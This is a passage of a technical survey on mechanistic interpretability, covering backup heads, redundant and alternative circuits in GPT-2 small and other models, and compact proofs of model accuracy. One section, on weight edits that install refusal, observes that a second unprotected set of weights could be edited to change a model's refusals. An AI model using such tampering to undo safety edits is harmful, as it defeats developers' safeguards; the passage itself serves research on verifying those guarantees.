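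The greater-than task provides an example in a trained model. GPT-2 small completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer (MLP1) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Earlier work had described most of the early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it. Layers in a chain should have negative cross-interactions, because ablating one already removes part of another's input. Several pairs did, but MLP2 overlapped with both MLP1 and MLP3.

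### What the two rankings miss

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the average effects on the margin for some of them.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
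| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising misses primary components as well as backups. It ranks name-mover 9.6 near the bottom because ablating that head alone slightly raises the margin. The four backups that most resemble name-movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by noising.

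The pure effect misses other heads. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, but the pure effect ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. The other eight behave like inputs to an AND gate, because restoring one of them has little effect while the heads that use its signal are still corrupted.

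How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the corrupted prompt. The rank correlation between their orderings of the heads, which would be 1 if the orderings matched, was 0.509 when the corrupted prompts had three different names. It was 0.919 when symmetric name replacements kept the repetition in the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

The ranking can be incomplete even when agreement is high. With symmetric replacement, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which otherwise ranks second. The clean and corrupted prompts both contain a repeated name, so comparing them no longer tests the heads that detect repetition. The effects also vary widely between prompts, which these averages don't show. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average.

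### Which heads back up the name-movers

The negative interactions may offer a shortcut for finding backups. A head with a negative interaction must overlap with something else, so the heads with the most negative values might be the ones that stand in for the name-movers. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name-movers and then noised each documented backup again.

| Backup head | INT | NIE in the intact model | NIE without the name-movers |
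|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |

The shortcut fails because INT measures a head's overlap with the rest of the model as a whole and can't identify which components overlap. Head 10.10 has the most negative interaction, but it doesn't become more important when the name-movers are removed. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction, yet removing the name-movers changes it from hurting performance on the task to helping it.

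This is consistent with the finding that the eight backups contribute more after a knockout, because that finding concerned their direct effects. A head's direct effect can grow while the total effect of ablating it stays the same, for example if other heads offset the change.

The sign of a cross-interaction can also be misleading. The negative name-movers have positive cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads but aren't their backups. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name-mover 10.7 does, from −1.25 to −0.62. The cross-interaction is positive because 10.7 does less harm, not because it takes over the role of 8.6. A researcher therefore needs to look at the effects themselves before calling two components redundant.

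### Removing more can do less damage

The same theorem applies to a circuit and its complement. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 on average. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the circuit alone ablated for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated. The cross-interaction is the difference between these effects, −2.52. The other heads therefore push towards the right answer when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

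In this experiment, the complement as a whole made the damage worse, even though some heads within it may compensate. That favours a removal claim on average, because a drop of 4.75 is larger than the average margin that Wang and colleagues measured and would leave the model preferring the wrong name. But it also means that the damage from ablating a larger set isn't a safe upper limit on the damage from ablating a smaller one. A proof that the behaviour disappears when every head is ablated wouldn't establish what happens when only the circuit is ablated.

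### Joint ablation in other models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in small transformers trained from scratch to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each model had four layers of four heads and was tested on lists longer than those in its training data. Ye looked for components that had large gradients but small effects when ablated alone. Ablating one of these components lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

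That ratio overstates the interaction, because it compares the loss from removing several components with the average loss from removing one. About 3.5 heads per model met Ye's criterion. If the joint ablations removed that many, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the actual drop would be about four times larger. Results also varied widely between the ten trained models. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14. In another, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

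Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. But the joint losses suggest that the components did matter, and that the gradients correctly showed this while single ablation missed it.

Joint ablation reveals backups only if the group includes both the primary components and their backups. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name-movers together reduced performance by 0.28, slightly less than the 0.30 predicted by adding their separate effects. Ablating the eight backups together reduced it by 0.30, compared with a predicted 0.37. The backup relationship isn't visible in either result. It appears only when all eleven heads are ablated, which reduces performance by 1.30.

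A model's weights may help researchers choose which components to test together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group in GPT-2 small contained all five of the induction heads Wang examined and two of the three name-movers. Ablating it destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, far more than the sum of the heads' separate effects. The heads in such a group aren't necessarily redundant, but grouping them this way saves researchers from searching every combination.

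Test models with known circuits are little help in judging whether a search method can find backups. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Noising and denoising give the same result in those models, so a method can recover every component in them and still miss most of the backups in a trained network.

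## Checking whether other circuits do the same job

A backup component contributes more when the primary component stops working, so researchers find backups by removing the known circuit and checking which components compensate. An alternative circuit is another subset of the same model that can produce the behaviour on its own, whether or not any component has failed.

Two parallel copies of a signal are both active in the intact model, whereas the backup b in the toy model is zero until p is ablated. This difference resembles the earlier one between overdetermination and preemption. We can't distinguish the two cases by their faithfulness scores, because measuring {b} requires ablating p, which switches b on.

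### Why a minimal circuit need not be the only one

A faithful circuit is minimal if removing any one of its components makes it unfaithful. We can know that a circuit is minimal without knowing whether other components could form another minimal circuit.

Such circuits can exist without any backups or parallel copies. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the margin, and the wrong answer starts 4.5 ahead. Any five components are then enough to produce the right answer, but four are too few. That gives 252 minimal circuits, which form 126 pairs in which the two circuits share no components. Removing any one of these circuits leaves the other five components and a margin of 0.5, so the removal claim is false for all 252. A self-repair test would find no self-repair, because no component responds to the loss of another.

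Exhaustive searches of small networks confirm that this happens after training. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers have only 21 connections but contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so if the full network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

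### The counting argument

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that there should be many anyway, because a large model has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs. They define a circuit by its connections, and their argument has four steps:

1. Treat the effect of a circuit on the logits as the sum of separate contributions from its connections.
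2. Round each sum to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If there are more circuits than possible rounded results, at least two circuits share a result, and their sums differ by at most δ in every logit.
3. If enough circuits share one result, they can't all consist of nearly the same connections, so at least two of them have low overlap.
4. If the top logit of the full model leads by at least γ, and every logit of a circuit is within less than γ/2 of the full model's, the circuit makes the same prediction. With a lead of 1.0 and shifts of at most 0.4, for example, the lead is still at least 0.2.

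For circuits that keep s of E connections, the number of circuits is the binomial coefficient C(E, s). The number of rounded results is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest possible size of one contribution and D is the number of prompts times the number of logits recorded for each. A low-overlap pair must exist if

C(E, s) / K > 1 + V

where V is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap too heavily with any given one.

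If 20 connections each contribute between 0 and 1 to a single logit, there are 184,756 possible circuits that keep ten of them. On one prompt, each circuit's contributions add up to between 0 and 10. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves 101 possible results, so at least 1,830 circuits have the same result. With two prompts, there are 10,201 possible combinations of results, so at least 19 circuits have the same combination. With three prompts, there are over a million combinations, more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits match.

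The theorem itself rests on five assumptions:

- Connections add their outputs to the residual stream, with no normalisation.
- Their effects on the logits also add up, apart from a small bounded error.
- The full model's top logit leads by at least γ on every prompt.
- The logits of the circuits stay within less than γ/2 of the full model's.
- Two sets of connections with low overlap make nearly equal total contributions.

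The counting argument gives conditions under which the last assumption holds, but not the one before it. It shows that two circuits are close to each other, but both could be far from the full model and wrong. Linearity is also doubtful because the circuits in the GPT-2 small experiments typically keep less than 4% of the connections, and removing the rest is a large change. Each new prompt multiplies the number of possible results while the number of circuits stays fixed, so the argument can't support a claim about a very large set of inputs. The theorem makes alternative circuits unsurprising, but the evidence that trained models have them comes from the experiments.

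### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues used DiscoGP, a search method that learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After it found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the two runs produced circuit A with 1,158 connections and circuit B with 1,289, out of about 32,500. Each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt.

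The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. The results for other tasks were similar:

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Shared connections | Shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% |
| Grammatical agreement (combined set) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 66.9% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% |

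For six narrower agreement tasks, the circuits shared between 5.3% and 7.5% of their connections. Most guarantees in this field would define a circuit as a set of components, and by that definition the last column shows that the circuits are mostly the same. They differ in how information travels between those components.

The researchers repeated the search 20 times for each task, and also ran it on Pythia-160M. The connections common to all 20 circuits were again a tiny share of the total. But the Pythia circuits for the indirect-object task averaged only 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that different circuits can do the task well.

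A stricter standard of faithfulness also rules out some of the alternative circuits a search would otherwise find. With another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar circuits for the indirect-object task shared 6% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution.

The 20 circuits that GPT-2 small yielded for the indirect-object task had 11 connections in common, and those 11 alone still gave over 90% accuracy. A further search reduced them to three:

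1. from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer
2. from that layer to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

Running only these three connections gives 86.7% accuracy, which is odd because head 10.7 is a negative name-mover and lowers the margin in the intact model. The head probably attends equally to every position in this circuit, because it receives nothing through its query and key inputs. It would then suppress the repeated name more than the other name, which favours the right answer. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the intact model doesn't use, and its accuracy is no evidence of how the model normally does the task.

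Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The three are harder to avoid as a group. When the researchers prohibited all of them, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It found working circuits when the researchers split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer is always in the same place within each half, so a circuit could succeed by copying the first name, for instance, without detecting any repetition.

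### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A search that finds no alternative circuit doesn't rule one out unless it covers every possibility. This is feasible for a small enough group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

Each question required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model must first identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons that most reduced the margin of the final answer ("Scar") over the intermediate one ("Simba") when patched with their values from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Patching all 12 usually flipped the model's answer to the intermediate one, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

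A few of the 12 were often enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

| Model | Questions the full group flips | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
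| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a margin of 4 or more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the link is exploratory, but it would follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose patching each neuron lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and a group of 12 contains two disjoint sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine from that group overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, which fits this explanation.

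These subsets are alternative ways to change an answer, which doesn't make them alternative circuits for producing it. If disrupting either of two separate groups breaks a behaviour, the model may need both, as an AND gate needs both its inputs. The result does rule out the common inference that if patching a group flips the answer, the model computes the answer in that group.

A separate experiment shows that a group of neurons can also pass the usual tests for a reason unrelated to the question's content. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations barely varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant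 value that the model relies on, with no sign that it removed anything about the particular country. In the two-step questions, by contrast, values from other questions did disrupt the answer. Those groups carry something specific to their question, although part of the effect of patching doesn't depend on inserting the right intermediate name.

### One mechanism or several

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), however, argues that low overlap alone is not enough evidence of distinct mechanisms, because circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. Researchers also have to test whether each circuit works under the conditions that produced the others.

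Its main task is copying. A model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the next word. The study drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for different bands looked different, with an average overlap as low as 37% in the largest model. Three results suggest that they nevertheless do the same thing:

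- Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those common to all five, in every model above 70 million parameters.
- Replacing a model's internal state at the last position with its state on a prompt from another band made it give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in the same models. Replacements from the same band did no better.

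The study also checked that its method could detect two mechanisms. It trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

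Much of the evidence from GPT-2 small fits the one-mechanism interpretation. The low-overlap circuits share most of their components, and the 11 connections common to all 20 do most of the task. Removing circuit A left 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. If B were an independent second route, the model should have kept working. Either both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share, or other parts of the model interfere with B when A is gone.

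The search was unlikely to find independent routes anyway, because DiscoGP rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, and removing one of two independent routes would leave the other working. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their circuits, unlike backups, are all active during normal operation. But measuring a circuit's accuracy with everything else set to zero can't establish that, for the same reason that {b} looks faithful in the toy model.

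The evidence for the one-mechanism interpretation is also limited to one family of models and two tasks: copying and, in a smaller replication, subject-verb agreement. The study distinguishes three sources of variation: noise in the search, several equally good subsets that describe one computation, and several independent pathways in the model. It finds direct support for the first two. According to the study, demonstrating the third would require ablating several circuits together.

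So there is good evidence that a faithful list of connections is rarely unique, but much less evidence that GPT-2 small has several separate mechanisms for one task. The difference matters most for removal claims, because they are false only if a route still works after the ablation.

Overlap is also a poor guide to mechanism when circuits are made of larger components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers used largely the same components across examples of a task. But with one of its two search methods, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task but shared few neurons across examples. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between one method's circuits for two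 different tasks.

### Circuits that depend on the input

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms without its faithfulness score revealing this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was 92% faithful on addition and 70% on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone was also 92% faithful on addition, but scored −17% on the boxes, which is worse than ablating everything. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, and 28% with both.

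They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of people in a sentence, for example, or switching from active to passive. For each variant they found a circuit and tested it on related variants. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than the estimated noise. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results for 136 pairs were:

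| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the one-way failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit found on prompts asking about the first object was 93% faithful on those prompts but 27% faithful on prompts asking about the eighth.

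A one-way failure doesn't prove that two variants use different mechanisms, because one variant's circuit may include everything the other variant requires and more. In the copying study, circuits found on rare words worked better on common words than vice versa, probably because they were larger. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. But either kind of failure limits what a guarantee can claim. A circuit found on sentences with two people supports a claim only about such sentences, and sentences with three people require a separate test.

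### Different weights that install refusal

Safety edits raise the same question, because they often target a small set of weights that seems to control a behaviour. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made chat models refuse more harmful requests by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They used two methods of assigning importance, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, to choose rows that seemed to promote compliance with harmful requests more than with harmless ones.

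The two methods chose very different rows. In all four models tested, only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. Yet zeroing either set installed refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal of requests involving hate or crime rose to between 82% and 95%, and the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. The choice of rows still mattered, since zeroing equally many random rows in the same layers produced 27% refusal on hate requests, compared with 81% for the rows chosen by relevance propagation.

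Eswar and colleagues conclude that many sets of rows would each be enough. Their experiment directly shows two for each model and type of harm, and the rows common to both might contribute disproportionately. They did not test whether either set is necessary. Still, two nearly disjoint sets are enough to invalidate some guarantees. If a developer shows that one set can switch refusal on and then protects only those rows against tampering, someone could still change the model's refusals by editing the other set. The researchers note that their construction could in principle be reversed to remove refusal, and they withheld any edits designed to do that.

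### What a reviewer should request

The necessary checks depend on the claim. A claim that a circuit is sufficient needs no evidence of uniqueness, but a claim that it is "the" mechanism does, and so does a claim that removing it removes the behaviour. A reviewer can ask for the following:

- Several extractions. The developer should vary the random seed, the prompts and the search method, and report the overlap in both components and connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most runs select.
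- A deliberate search for alternatives. One run should penalise reuse of the known circuit. At least one should also drop any reward for breaking the task on removal, since that reward hides independent routes.
- Joint removal. If the search finds circuits A and B, the developer should remove A, then B, then both, and report the remaining margin each time. If the behaviour survives each single removal but not the joint one, the model has redundant routes.
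- A strict measure of faithfulness. The circuit should match the model's margin or output distribution, as well as its choice of answer. The test should keep only the selected connections. In the copying study, also keeping every other outgoing connection from the same components raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.
- Transfer between inputs. The developer should test the circuit on every variant that the guarantee covers and report each result separately, because an average can hide a variant on which the circuit fails.
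- Two kinds of control. Random components from the same layers test whether the choice of components matters. Values from other inputs test whether those components carry anything specific to the task.
- Results for smaller subsets. For a group of about 12 units, the developer can test every subset and report the smallest ones that have the effect, any that are disjoint, and the original margin on each prompt.

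## Proving a model's behaviour when part of it is unexplained

A proof about the intact model can rely on the part that researchers understand and assume the worst case for everything else. It therefore doesn't have to rule out every backup and alternative circuit, which no feasible search can do in a large model.

### From an interpretation to a bound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such proofs for small transformers. Each proof has two parts:

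- A program C takes a model's weights and computes a number.
- A mathematical argument Q shows that, for any weights at all, this number is no higher than the accuracy of the model with those weights.

Running C on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The researchers use their interpretation of the model to design C, but Q holds whether or not the interpretation is correct. If it is wrong, C returns a low number, perhaps zero, but never one higher than the model's actual accuracy.

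Q is short and stays the same for every model, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations that C performs. Running the model on every possible input also proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it takes a huge number of operations. A compact proof takes far fewer, but usually gives only a lower bound on the accuracy.

An interpretation explains only part of a model. C handles the rest with what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation, which assigns the values that would damage performance most. Suppose an unexplained component contributes somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5 to the margin. Mean ablation might set its contribution to 0 and show no loss, whereas pessimal ablation sets it to −0.5. If the model still gives the right answer at −0.5, it does so for every value in the range, including the component's actual value.

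### Finding the largest of four numbers

The test model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The table shows average results for four of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried.

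| Proof | What the program checks | Accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence of four numbers | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Combinations of up to three numbers | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, with more parts bounded separately | 0.349 | 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof avoids this because attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof only has to check sequences that contain the largest number (40), the last number (25) and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The proof also assumes the worst order for the numbers. It uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its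 bound is less than five percentage points lower.

Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for the sub-cubic proof. Instead, it checks the largest number together with the last one, and assumes the worst possible effect from any third number well below the largest. This cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The models' accuracy is unchanged, but the proof establishes the right answer on fewer inputs.

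Pessimal and ordinary ablation can give very different estimates of how much a component matters. For example, one part of the attention calculation depends on the positions of the numbers. Setting this part to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so it would seem irrelevant in an ordinary ablation test. A proof still has to bound how much this part could redirect the head's attention on the worst input.

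### How small errors compound

The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices. One direction in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so approximating the product by that direction alone introduces only a small error into a proof.

A proof can use fewer operations by approximating each matrix separately instead of multiplying the matrices together. This leaves out how the small errors combine, so the error bound must cover the worst case, in which they reinforce each other as much as possible. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise.

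Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem in this model, but not in one with nonlinear steps between them. In Filan's (2025) interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross distinguished two kinds of noise. The first does nothing useful anywhere in the network, and further training might suppress it. The second comes from circuits that do important work on other inputs, so training can't simply remove it. Backup heads may contribute the second kind, since those in GPT-2 small also copy names on some ordinary text.

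### Where backups enter

A backup component that the interpretation leaves out is another unexplained component. The bound stays sound as long as the range assumed for the backup includes every value it takes on the stated inputs. A range taken from sampled activations doesn't guarantee this, because inputs that weren't sampled could produce values outside it. For a claim about the intact model, the range doesn't need to include the larger values that the backup would take after an ablation.

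Each unexplained component can still loosen the bound. Suppose the explained part of a model guarantees a margin of 3, and each unexplained component can lower it by at most 0.5:

- With five such components, the margin is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the model gives the right answer.
- With six, the margin is at least 3 − 3 = 0, so the proof no longer guarantees the right answer.

The model itself may be very reliable. If the six contributions were independent and equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, all six would be negative on only one input in 64. But the proof can't use that unless someone first proves that the contributions behave this way.

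In a language model, each unexplained component can lower the margin only very slightly before the proof fails. Even if the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit guaranteed GPT-2 small's average margin of 3.56 on every prompt, the proof would fail if each of the other 118 heads could lower it by 0.031. This calculation also ignores the MLP layers. A backup component would not weaken the guarantee if the proof showed that it never lowers the margin.

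### Bounding related components together

Bounds also become loose when a proof treats related components as independent. Suppose a primary component adds p to the margin, where p is 1 on some inputs and 3 on others. A later component, the counterweight, adds −0.7p, give or take 0.1, so its contribution rises as the primary's signal weakens.

If the proof bounds the two components separately, the primary adds at least 1 and the counterweight adds at least −2.1 − 0.1 = −2.2. These bounds sum to −1.2, so the proof fails. But the separate bounds combine a weak primary with the counterweight's response to a strong one, which never happens. If the proof bounds the components together, their total is at least 0.3p − 0.1, where p is the primary's contribution. That is 0.2 when p is 1 and 0.8 when p is 3, so together the two components always help the right answer.

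Gross and colleagues use the same idea in what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to examine two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately lets y take a different value in each. Instead, let ḡ(y) be the average of g over z. Then

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

The first term on the right keeps the effects of y together, and the second is small if g depends only slightly on z. In the counterweight example, y determines p, ḡ is −0.7p and the second term is −0.1, which gives the correct minimum of 0.2. The last row of the table lacks this refinement, which raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations.

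Gross and colleagues used the trick on parts of their attention-only model, but they did not describe those parts as a primary and its counterweight, so applying it to self-repair is an inference. A joint bound for such a pair would need an inequality that links the two contributions on every input in the stated set, whatever the other components do. Coefficients fitted to averages can't establish that inequality.

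Joint bounds also take more work. If two components each have ten relevant states, examining them separately means checking 20 cases, while examining them together means checking up to 100. A third related component with ten states raises the maximum to 1,000.

The extra work can give a stronger guarantee, because a joint bound can account for how the backup compensates. In the toy model with s = 1, suppose we can prove only that p lies between 0.4 and 1. The backup b then lies between 0 and 0.6, so separate bounds guarantee only that the output is at least 0.4. But b always equals 1 − p, so a joint bound shows that the output is exactly 1.

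### Several frequencies that each add the same numbers

Networks that learn arithmetic often spread one calculation over several parallel copies. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers, a and b, and output the remainder after division by 59. The 512 neurons in the MLP layer fall into groups, each of which works at its own frequency k. The main model has four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each group's contribution to the logit of a candidate answer c is roughly proportional to

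|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first factor makes each group weak on some inputs. When a − b is 27, for example, the first factor is only 0.03 for frequency 12, but 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98 for the other three frequencies.

This formula shows how much we can lose by treating the copies separately. If the four groups had equal weight, the logit of the right answer would be the sum of their first factors. The minimum of that sum over all 59 possible differences (modulo 59) is about 1.4. But each factor can fall to 0.03 on its own, so adding four separate minimums gives only 0.11. The joint calculation still takes much less computation than running all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

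The model also compensates within each group, without any ablation. Most neurons carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, and this signal supports the right answer when the group's first factor is close to zero.

Yip and colleagues bounded the error in the MLP layer's calculation at each frequency, but they did not prove a bound on the logit by this route. In their interpretation, the neurons in a group approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. The program needs only the weights, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons plus the number of points to evaluate.

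| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit below 1 is informative, but these limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. One reason is that extra rectangles in one region partly offset missing ones in the next, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. The limits apply to the main calculation within each group, not to the whole model's accuracy.

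### One margin for all the copies

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds for a computation split into parallel circuits. Their networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of combining them. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which form several circuits whose outputs add up. The proof works as follows:

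1. Label each neuron with the circuit it seems to belong to.
2. Build an idealised network in which every circuit works exactly as the interpretation describes.
3. Compute the margin of the idealised network with all its circuits running. Symmetry makes this margin the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
4. For each input, bound how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones.
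5. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than this distance.

The real network must be right on every input counted in the last step. Parallel circuits cause no difficulty, because the proof does not require deciding which one produces the answer. If two circuits each guarantee a margin of 2, their sum guarantees at least 4. Only differences between the real and idealised networks lower the bound. If the labels miss a circuit, the distance between the two networks grows and the bound falls, but it remains true.

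Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was zero for about half of the networks. Many of these did not match the interpretation. In some, the circuits lacked neurons that the idealised version needs.

An earlier interpretation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time, although Wu and colleagues agree that it identifies real properties of the neurons. A low bound is therefore weak evidence against an interpretation, but a high bound is strong evidence for one, and stronger than some intervention experiments provide. For example, Wu and colleagues took the interventions that earlier researchers had used to test that interpretation and repeated them on networks to which it could not apply, and the results still seemed to support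 it.

### The largest models so far

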